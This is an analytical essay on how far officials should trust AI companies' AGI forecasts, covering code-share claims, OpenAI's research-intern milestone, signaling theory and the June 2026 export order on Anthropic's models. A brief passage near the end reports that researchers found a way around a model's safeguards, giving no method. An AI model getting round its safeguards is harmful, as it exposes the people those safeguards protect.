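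Amodei didn't concede that his forecast about AI writing 90% of code was wrong. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists reported that answer. When Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly.

Something similar happened in January 2026, when Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its new production code (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). It would probably not have announced that figure if the true share were near 100%. In a November amendment to the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written over 90% of code contributions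 in September (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). Both times, an executive speaking informally gave a higher number than the evidence or the company's later statements supported.

If those figures count roughly the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% sometime between June and September 2026, 15 to 18 months after Amodei predicted it would take three to six. Redwood, which caught his mistake, had guessed 9 to 15 months, which was probably a little too optimistic as well.

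Redwood also tried to score the forecast. It took "three to six months" to mean a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure, the actual outcome. It then estimated that its own author would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit", which means giving failure a little over twice that probability, or just above 70%. The author had predicted the failure but hadn't published a probability, so this part of the score relies on memory.

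Amodei's forecast looks less wrong now than it did in 2025. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, was planned a year ahead as a chance to laugh at the forecast, but it concludes that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mostly put it too simply. The share of Google's code generated by AI rose from 50% in the fall of 2025 to 75% the following April, so the trend wasn't limited to Anthropic.

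Writing more code also doesn't make engineers proportionally more productive. Europa Press reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate how much the company's extra code sped up its work. Using a standard economic model, it found a speed-up of 2.75 to 2.91 times if all code were equally useful, and 2.33 to 2.66 times if AI mainly sped up unimportant code. Even these estimates could be too high, because AI may use twice as many lines to do the same thing, and engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered to write without it.

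### Agents at work

Altman (2025) wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In the same post, he said he believed that agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies".

2025 fits that description fairly well for programmers, since AI was writing about half of the new code at both Google and Anthropic by the fall, but not for other work done on a computer. The *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent produced work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

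The index is harder than most benchmarks because a client wouldn't accept 80% of an animation or a floor plan. It is therefore a better guide to whether an agent can replace a worker than to whether it can help one. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. In 13 months, agents had gone from failing nearly every project to completing about two in five. Altman was early, but it would have been a bigger mistake to read the 2.5% score as proof that agents were a fantasy.

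The same results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era". In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra completes only about 21% of freelance projects, which doesn't meet the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

Altman has also tried to lower expectations. Two weeks after the post about agents, rumors spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, started partly by hints from its own staff. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again", that OpenAI had not built AGI, and that people should cut their expectations "100x". In February he added that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024.

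In the same month that he told the public AGI wasn't coming in February, he told Trump that it would come within the presidential term, so those corrections don't show that he was modest about AGI in general. Both statements can be true, but a rumor about the next month could embarrass OpenAI within weeks, whereas nobody can check what he told Trump until January 2029.

### The research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman announced OpenAI's goal of creating an automated research intern by September 2026. The goal matters because AI that does AI research could speed up everything else. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as calling both this goal and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 "plausible".

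On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. Some coverage omitted that the result was OpenAI's own assessment, including the headline of Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

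Most of OpenAI's published evidence is about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Researchers wouldn't keep using agents this heavily if they were useless, so the intern is more than an empty slogan. But an agent that works for eight hours and accomplishes nothing still adds a workday to the count.

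The figures on success are more informative and less favorable to OpenAI. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of several difficulty levels. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. That sounds like how an intern works, so OpenAI's verdict is reasonable by its own definition. An outside body could test the verdict by choosing research tasks that take a few days and counting how many the system finishes.

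OpenAI also admitted things that a company trying to exaggerate would leave out. It wrote that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest, that extra computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments, and that it doesn't know how to automate research fully and safely.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic relied most on its forecast of powerful AI when it asked for chip controls and power stations. The forecast's deadline is a few months away. Anthropic defines powerful AI strictly enough that each part of the definition can be checked separately.

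One part of the prediction is the ability of a Nobel Prize winner across most disciplines. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but AI has reached an equivalent level in it. When FrontierMath launched Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than in the previous 33 years.

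These proofs also confirm Altman's forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights. If anything, the forecast was too cautious. He also wrote that robots capable of real-world work might arrive in 2027, but it is too early to judge that forecast.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, however, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new drug still has to go through trials in people. Anthropic's definition also includes biology and engineering, where AI has not produced a comparable series of famous results.

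The definition also includes using a computer as a person does, for days or weeks at a time. The Remote Labor Index is the closest measure of that, and a score of 41.3% is too low for a system that is supposed to match a highly capable employee. At the past year's pace, a model could pass 80% before long, but it would have to do so very soon to meet the early 2027 date.

In March 2025, Amodei gave a more cautious forecast than Anthropic's public summary did. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that such models would take "another two years, three years, maybe four years", which extends the forecast to March 2029, and that he was 70% or 80% confident. The summary gives only the early end of that range, so officials who read nothing else would have missed the later years and the 20% or 30% chance that he was wrong.

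Amodei has since allowed himself a wider margin of error. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to look back over three years, he said that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is large for a forecast that said "late 2026", and for a government deciding how many power stations AI will need by 2027, though it would be respectable for a forecast about 2040.

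Anthropic's amended stock market filing makes a new claim that the company might be about to reach its internal threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, Europa Press reports. The company based this on internal estimates and on models it expects to build, not current ones. It also warned that the data arrive late, so it might not recognize the acceleration until it has already happened, which gives outsiders good reason to be unsure about the timing too.

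### Forecasters without a frontier company

Critics of the companies often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics.

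The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive. A researcher could have ticked "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030, if they thought someone would find a new method in time. It's also unclear what counts as a current approach. Today's models still descend from those of early 2025, but developers now rely far more on training them by trial and error on tasks and rewarding success. If AGI arrived next year, the 76% could say this training was a new method, while the companies could say it was a current approach taken further. The survey is good evidence that the companies' confidence wasn't the consensus in the field, but we can't test its result by checking whether AGI arrives by a particular date.

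Forecasts from panels that answered dated questions are easier to judge. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022, and the result was about 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. For four AI milestones whose outcomes were known by the summer of 2025, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of one of these, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, at 2.3%. Two AI companies reported gold-level results in July 2025.

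The panelists, who had nothing to sell, also made large errors, but they underestimated AI progress rather than overestimating it. Those who knew the most about AI did better. Skeptics who took the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign of a plateau also underestimated progress.

By November 2026 the outsiders had changed their forecasts but still disagreed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In a debate Patel hosted that month, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for the full automation of work. Erdil isn't a complete outsider, because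 he co-founded Mechanize, a startup that sells training environments to AI developers, but a forecast as late as 2040 is unlikely to help it sell them.

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Matching every expert depends on the models, while automating all work also depends on robots, laws and customers. The same difference explains much of the contrast between the companies and the panels. One person could easily have underestimated test scores, as the panels did, and also expected AI to do people's jobs too soon, as Musk, Altman and Amodei mostly did.

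The companies' timelines were off by less than their critics would expect. Amodei's best-known miss was about a year, while the superforecasters had given a gold medal a less than 3% chance in the year it happened. An official who believed the companies in 2022 would have expected most things too early, but would have been less surprised by 2026 than one who trusted the superforecasters. The direction of the errors does support the critics, because every clear miss in the table was a prediction that came too early, and that kind of error helps a company raise money.

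### Why the scores are rough

The table may make the companies look more overconfident than they are. Only forecasts with short deadlines can have failed by now, and those were the boldest. Shane Legg's even odds of AGI by 2028 and Demis Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years can't be tested yet. The forecasts in the table are also famous, and forecasts often become famous because they sound outrageous.

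Companies choose which of their past predictions to publicize. Amodei told the Council that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that models would earn billions of dollars and help people program within five years. That came true, but he was recalling the prediction from memory, and we don't know what else they predicted. Ilya Sutskever's 2017 emails, which became public only because of a lawsuit, include forecasts about robotics and adversarial examples that failed within three years.

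Hedged forecasts are also a problem, because a speaker who says "may" or "plausible" can't be proved wrong, yet listeners tend to hear a promise. Amodei's estimate of 70% to 80% is more useful, but one forecast can't show whether he is well calibrated. If he is, about thirty of every forty forecasts he makes at 75% should come true. None of the companies has published a list of forecasts with probabilities that would allow this check.

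A company can also help its own forecast come true. Redwood notes that Anthropic's staff may use Claude as much as possible to learn from it, which raises the share of AI-written code even where a person would have done the job as well. OpenAI had a year to build the system that it would later judge to be an intern. Neither company can do much to speed up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a freelance client's approval, so results of that kind are better evidence than anything a company measures internally.

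## How much an interested party's claim should move an official

Officials often have to decide about chips, power stations or contracts before a company's forecast can be checked or anyone outside the company has tested its model. They may have little evidence except the word of a company that gains if they believe it. That gain affects how often the company would make the claim if it were false, though it doesn't determine whether the claim is true.

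### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon be able to do a month of engineering work unaided. She thinks the company would say this capability was near 90% of the time if it were true and, because investors like to hear it, 60% of the time if it were false. An outside test would come out positive 80% of the time if the capability were near and 10% of the time if it weren't. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such situations.

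| What the official learns | Capability near | Not near | Chance that it is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The company says it is near | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| The company doesn't say so | 20 | 320 | 6% |
| The company says so, and the test is positive | 144 | 48 | 75% |
| The company says so, and the test is negative | 36 | 432 | 8% |

The claim raises the chance by only seven points, from 20% to 27%, because the company is only one and a half times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false. Silence is more informative, since a company this eager to talk would usually have spoken up if it had anything to announce. A positive test result raises the chance much more than the claim does. It is eight times as likely if the capability is near as if it is not, so the test alone would have raised the chance from 20% to 67%.

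If the company would make the claim whether or not it was true, hearing it leaves the chance that it's true at 20%. The company's willingness to say it anyway is only a reason to ignore the claim, though people who distrust AI companies sometimes treat it as evidence that the claim is false.

Hearing a company make a claim should lower an official's confidence in it only if the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false. That could happen if companies with stalled research talked up AGI to keep their investors, while companies with alarming models kept quiet to avoid an export order. Suppose a company would make the claim 50% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. An official who thought the claim had a 20% chance of being true would lower that to 17% after hearing it, and raise it to 24% if the company stayed silent. A critic who thinks the companies' claims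 are evidence against AGI needs to show that they behave this way, which a profit motive alone doesn't establish.

The official may also be unsure whether the company is candid or opportunistic. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely. Either kind would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true. If it were false, a candid company would make it 30% of the time and an opportunistic one 90%, which averages out to the 60% in the example. Hearing the claim should still make her believe it a little more, raising the chance that the capability is near to 27%, but she should also trust the company less, because the chance that it is opportunistic rises from 50% to 68%. If she then learned that the company was candid, the chance that the capability is near would rise to 43%, so checking a company's old forecasts and private emails is worthwhile.

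If four companies made the same claim independently, the chance that it is true would rise from 20% to 56%. But the companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and court the same investors, so they could easily all be wrong together, and their agreement should raise the chance by less.

Even a seven-point rise in the estimated chance that a capability will arrive can justify a cheap precaution. If preparing costs $10 million and saves $40 million should the capability arrive, it is worth doing whenever that chance is above 25%. The claim alone is enough to raise the estimate past 25%, but not nearly enough to justify a program that pays off only above 50%.

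### When talk is free

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. Predictions of AGI come close to that. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things. Dean's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2017), derive a simple case step by step.

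Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how near a capability is, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. The official wants her preparations to match it exactly, while the company wants her to prepare 0.1 more, because preparations bring it contracts. This 0.1 is the company's bias.

The company can't credibly report the exact number. If the official took reports at face value, a company that knew the number was 0.4 would report 0.5, and if she learned to subtract 0.1, the company would add more than 0.1.

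It can still credibly say "low" or "high". Suppose it says "low" below some cutoff x and "high" above it. The official will prepare for the middle of whichever range she hears, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". At the cutoff, the company must not care which word it uses, or it would have a reason to move the cutoff. The level it wants there, x + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between her two responses:

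x + 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, so x = 0.3.

"Low" then means anything from 0 to 0.3, and "high" means anything from 0.3 to 1. There is no room for a third message, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. A bias of 0.05 would leave room for three messages. At 0.25 or more, the official would learn nothing from what the company says.

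Even two vague messages reduce the official's typical error from about 0.29 to 0.18. "Low" rules out 70% of the scale and "high" only 30%, so a company tells her more when it admits that something is far off. By this reasoning, Altman's statement that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month deserved more weight than his company's later talk of an "AGI era".

The official could also ignore whatever the company says. Dean points out that this "babbling" outcome is always possible, because a company that nobody listens to has no reason to say anything informative, which in turn leaves the official with no reason to listen. Dismissing every company statement as hype may therefore encourage the company to exaggerate more.

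Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI companies. In the model, the official knows the size and direction of the company's bias. A real official has to guess both, and the direction can change with the subject because companies have reason to exaggerate some abilities and understate others. The company in the model also knows the truth, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic knows when AGI will arrive, so an official has to allow for honest mistakes as well as deliberate distortion.

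The model also has only one listener, whereas investors, customers, job applicants, regulators and foreign governments all hear what Anthropic says in public about a new AI system. That can keep a company more honest, because a statement that makes the system sound powerful to investors also makes it sound dangerous to regulators. But the company can avoid this constraint by telling each audience something different in private. Officials should therefore compare what they hear in meetings with what the company tells its investors.

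### Claims backed by a cost

A costly statement or act isn't always credible. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained that the cost has to be higher for people who lack the quality they are signaling. In his example, an employer can't tell workers who produce 1 unit of value from workers who produce 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net only 0.5 by getting the education, so he goes without it and takes the wage of 1. A more productive worker would net 1.25, so he gets it. The employer can then tell them apart, even if they learned nothing useful at school.

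Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups. But if education were equally burdensome for both, they would make the same choice, and it wouldn't show who belonged to which group. So to judge a company's sacrifice, we should ask whether the company would have lost more by making it if it didn't believe its own claim. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon fails that test as a signal of when Amodei expects AGI.

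Project Glasswing is better evidence of capability. Anthropic gave Mythos to Apple, Google and Microsoft, which employ many people who could tell whether it worked, so a weak model would have embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are better evidence that it expects to sell a lot of AI than that it expects powerful AI by 2027. They would be ruinous if demand for AI collapsed, but they could pay off through ordinary growth without AGI.

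Spence assumed that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, so they need signals like education. AI companies deal with the government regularly, so officials could rely partly on their track records instead. However, reputation discourages exaggeration only if someone checks a company's claims against results, and AGI forecasts take years to check. A company hurrying to go public may care more about this year's share price than about its credibility in 2030.

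Officials can also ask for a guarantee. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered products whose quality is hard to describe or verify, such as cars. A buyer can easily see whether a car breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a promise of quality. In Grossman's model, buyers suspect that a product is bad if the seller offers less than a full warranty.

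An agency could similarly pay an AI company for each task its agents complete to an agreed standard. A company with poor agents would lose money on those terms, but with a fixed fee it would earn the same however well they worked. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product, whereas an AI system may fail because the agency gave it bad data. Guarantees are also of little use for claims about AGI. If the government builds power stations for a system that never arrives, a refund of the company's fee won't cover the cost.

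### What silence reveals

Companies also make claims that outsiders can check, such as a model's score on a published benchmark. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the theory of cheap talk with an approach in which people can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Grossman and Paul Milgrom both used this approach in 1981.

In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside, and buyers can count them for free after the sale. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. He therefore does best by telling the truth, even if there are only a few apples.

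Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of information about his product. If buyers can take in only a few of them, the salesman reports the best ones, and buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst he reported. An official could read a launch announcement this way. If a company shows eight comparable benchmark scores, she should assume any it left out are no better than the lowest of the eight.

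This is a reason to be suspicious of the economic-work score that OpenAI omitted when it launched Astra. But the argument works only if outsiders know the company has the score. Milgrom's main result requires that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but AI companies don't publish a list of every test they run. Visitors to LMArena couldn't hold Meta's unpublished scores against it because they didn't know it had privately tested 27 versions. Requiring companies to register their tests in advance would help, because outsiders could then see when a result was missing.

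Silence is also ambiguous when a company can't safely publish its results, as with the unpatched flaws that Mythos found. In Grossman's example every buyer wants more apples, but strong hacking skills appeal to only some of a model's audience and frighten others. If a company says nothing about those skills, the model may be too weak to boast about or so strong that the company fears a ban. The company can partly solve this problem by showing the results privately to a government tester such as AISI.

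However, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that better outside information can leave a decision-maker worse off when disclosure is costly. If a company expects AISI's tests to reveal an ability anyway, it has less reason to pay to prove it. An official may therefore need to require disclosure from companies even when she has good testers.

Some claims, like Brockman's about AGI, are too vague for any of this to apply. Grossman's example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Patients can't check this claim because they don't know what "best" means.

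### Threat inflation

Economists usually assume that the listener understands the speaker's incentives and discounts the speaker's claims accordingly. Political scientists who study threat inflation ask why governments often fail to do this. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited a 2009 book on the subject, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify.

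Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war offers some signs of bias. One is a series of worst-case claims on largely unrelated questions, since an unbiased analyst would expect some of the answers to be less alarming. Another is accepting weak evidence for a threat while demanding strong evidence against it. OpenAI showed something like the first sign in its March 2025 submission, where it tied quite different issues to the threat from China.

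In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder explained how interested experts can mislead a state. A military service or an industry that profits from a threat gains a lot by arguing that the threat is serious, and it often knows more about the subject than anyone else. Each taxpayer pays only a little of the cost, so few study the question or argue back. Officials then hear many accurate facts that all favor one side. They go wrong if they treat those facts as a fair sample, or count several groups with the same interest as independent confirmation. Leaders who repeat these claims to win support may also come to believe them.

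The Pentagon runs this risk when it relies on the four AI companies for forecasts and buying advice. But AI policy debates have organized groups on opposing sides, unlike some of Snyder's cases. An official who hears about China from both Nvidia and Anthropic gets a less one-sided selection of facts, though neither company has much reason to mention facts that hurt both.

The definition of threat inflation also depends on what a disinterested analysis would conclude, and disinterested people can be wrong. The superforecasters were wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad, and by their standard, a company that gave AI an even chance of a gold medal by 2025 would have seemed to be grossly exaggerating.

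## Where officials believed too much and where too little

An official can turn out to be wrong without having made a mistake. If she gives each of several breakthroughs a 10% chance on good evidence, about one in ten should still happen. She is miscalibrated if her confidence or her preparations did not fit what she could have known at the time. She can also get one right and the other wrong, for instance by thinking AGI quite likely and preparing nothing for it.

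This standard guards against hindsight. AI has advanced so fast since 2024 that almost any alarm from that year now looks wise and almost any doubt foolish, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The reasoning matters because critics say officials fell for company hype, while defenders say officials dismissed honest warnings as hype. Officials may also have gone wrong for reasons that had little to do with the companies.

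### The commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on how economic ties with China affect national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which its 12 members unanimously approved in November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The USCC wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give government orders for AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

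The program could have been worth a lot of money to the AI companies, but the commissioners gave Congress little to judge it by. Tong noted for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that they didn't offer a specific investment strategy. Their definition of AGI was also muddled, because it covered systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains but required them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equaled the best mathematicians would meet the first requirement but not the second, so the program's managers wouldn't know when they had finished.

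The weakest part was the claim about China. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the 793-page report mentions AGI only when discussing the recommendation and offers no evidence that China was racing to build it. Helberg may not have been neutral, since Transformer describes him as an adviser to the CEO of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. But the other eleven commissioners also voted for the report, and there is no public evidence that a company persuaded them to.

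Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) the following February that Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. That is a sensible attitude to emergencies, but a poor argument for this program, because no finding about China could count against it. DeepSeek's release of R1 two weeks earlier seemed to prove Kuiken right. R1 showed that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models, but not that the Chinese government was racing to AGI.

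In November 2024 it was reasonable to think that AGI might arrive within several years and to want the government to prepare. But the commission was wrong to recommend a crash program without establishing that China had one. It could first have asked Congress to find out whether Beijing was pooling computing power. Transformer's reporter later looked into this and found no sign of it. An unnecessary Manhattan Project could have wasted money and led China to start the race that the commission feared.

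If anything, the commissioners weren't suspicious enough of the companies' motives. Kuiken said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The commissioners' own role may have influenced them more than anything the companies told them. Congress created the commission to monitor the security risks of trade with China, and people with that job are likely to notice a Chinese threat more readily than the lack of one.

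### What Congress did instead

Congress chose a much cheaper option in the defense bill enacted in December 2025, which created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee would study technologies that could lead to AGI and how advanced AI might affect military operations. In June 2026, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon.

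Congress could justify creating a committee even if it thought AGI was fairly unlikely, because a committee costs almost nothing compared with a Manhattan Project. The timing is harder to justify. The law gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, six days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, and if Anthropic's forecast is right, powerful AI could exist before Congress reads it.

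The commission's own staff later undercut the case for a race. Luong (2026) wrote in *Two Loops* that China was seeking AI leadership through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough model. Chinese officials use a term often translated as AGI, but Luong explains that it means broadly capable AI, often for uses such as manufacturing, and doesn't imply human-level intelligence.

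Spending supports this interpretation. Luong cites an estimate that four large American tech companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put China's spending as high as $98 billion. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its strategy or adopted it because it couldn't get enough chips.

Luong also wrote in a heading that the American bet on scaling "hits diminishing returns". Luong meant that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains, and added that better designs and training methods were still improving them. But a congressional aide who read only the heading might have concluded that AI progress was slowing, two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos.

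### "Effectively proven wrong"

In 2025, two White House advisers made the opposite mistake and believed too little. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 to a lukewarm reception. Two days later one of them, David Sacks, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post. Sacks said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the best models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He also called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

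Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead of the others, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) treated as his main point. But this is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve, because five companies that all progress quickly will also have similar scores and overtake one another. Sacks praised AI companies' progress and acknowledged that the situation "could change".

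Sriram Krishnan was less careful when he called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". A disappointing product launch in 2025 could make a forecast for 2027 less likely to come true, but it could not prove the forecast wrong. Suppose an official had given AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, and thought a launch as disappointing as GPT-5's was half as likely if AGI was that close as if it was not. She should then have lowered her estimate to about 11%, which is still too high to ignore.

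Krishnan also had better evidence available than one launch. In July two companies had reported gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House that year, as saying that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, but OpenAI had released so many models in between that it looked like a small step.

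Suspicion of the companies doesn't seem to have been the main cause of this mistake either. Sacks argued from the models' performance, and Krishnan seems to have relied mainly on GPT-5. OpenAI's hype probably contributed, because Altman had raised expectations so high that a decent improvement looked like a failure. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* points out that earlier releases had helped policymakers grasp how fast AI was advancing. Exaggeration can therefore lead officials to believe too little if they treat one disappointing product as a test of the whole forecast.

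The two men's views also suited White House policy. By the time they made their statements in August, the White House had already decided to scrap Biden's chip rule and let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, so the statements can't have caused those decisions. But the statements helped justify those decisions and the H200 sales that Trump allowed in December, because there is less reason to keep chips from China if AGI is far off. In January 2026 Sacks was still warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

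Krishnan was right if "imminent" meant within months, since AGI by most definitions didn't arrive in the following year. But the government also needed to prepare for AI systems that are dangerous without being AGI, such as a model that is very good at breaking into computers but can't do most office jobs.

### Eight weeks after Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the administration had no settled process for deciding who should get such a model. At first Anthropic chose the users itself through Project Glasswing, but by May the Commerce Department was involved in those choices. On June 2, eight weeks after the announcement, Trump asked companies in an executive order to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the period was reportedly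 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

Eight weeks is quick for a government, and officials deserve credit for changing their minds about a policy they had defended so recently. But they had to design the process when the model was already in use. If they had taken the possibility seriously the previous August, they could have agreed on tests, legal powers and a way for companies to appeal before they needed them. Congress was also partly responsible, since it hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law. The lack of preparation became obvious ten days after Trump signed the order.

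### The export order of June 12

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards and limited Mythos 5 to selected users. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't identify foreign nationals at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

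The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain American technology.

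Both grounds raised legal problems. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet didn't count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

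According to public reports, the government acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that the capability shown was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)".

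Two months earlier, however, the company had said that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, because in June Anthropic was comparing GPT-5.5 only with what Fable had done in one demonstration, not with everything Mythos could do. But each statement suited the company's needs at the time. Anthropic was announcing its models when it stressed how unusual they were, and the government had taken them away by the time it described this result as ordinary.

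Officials could have tested whether the June comparison was honest by giving GPT-5.5 the same task. There is no public sign that they did so before sending the letter. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

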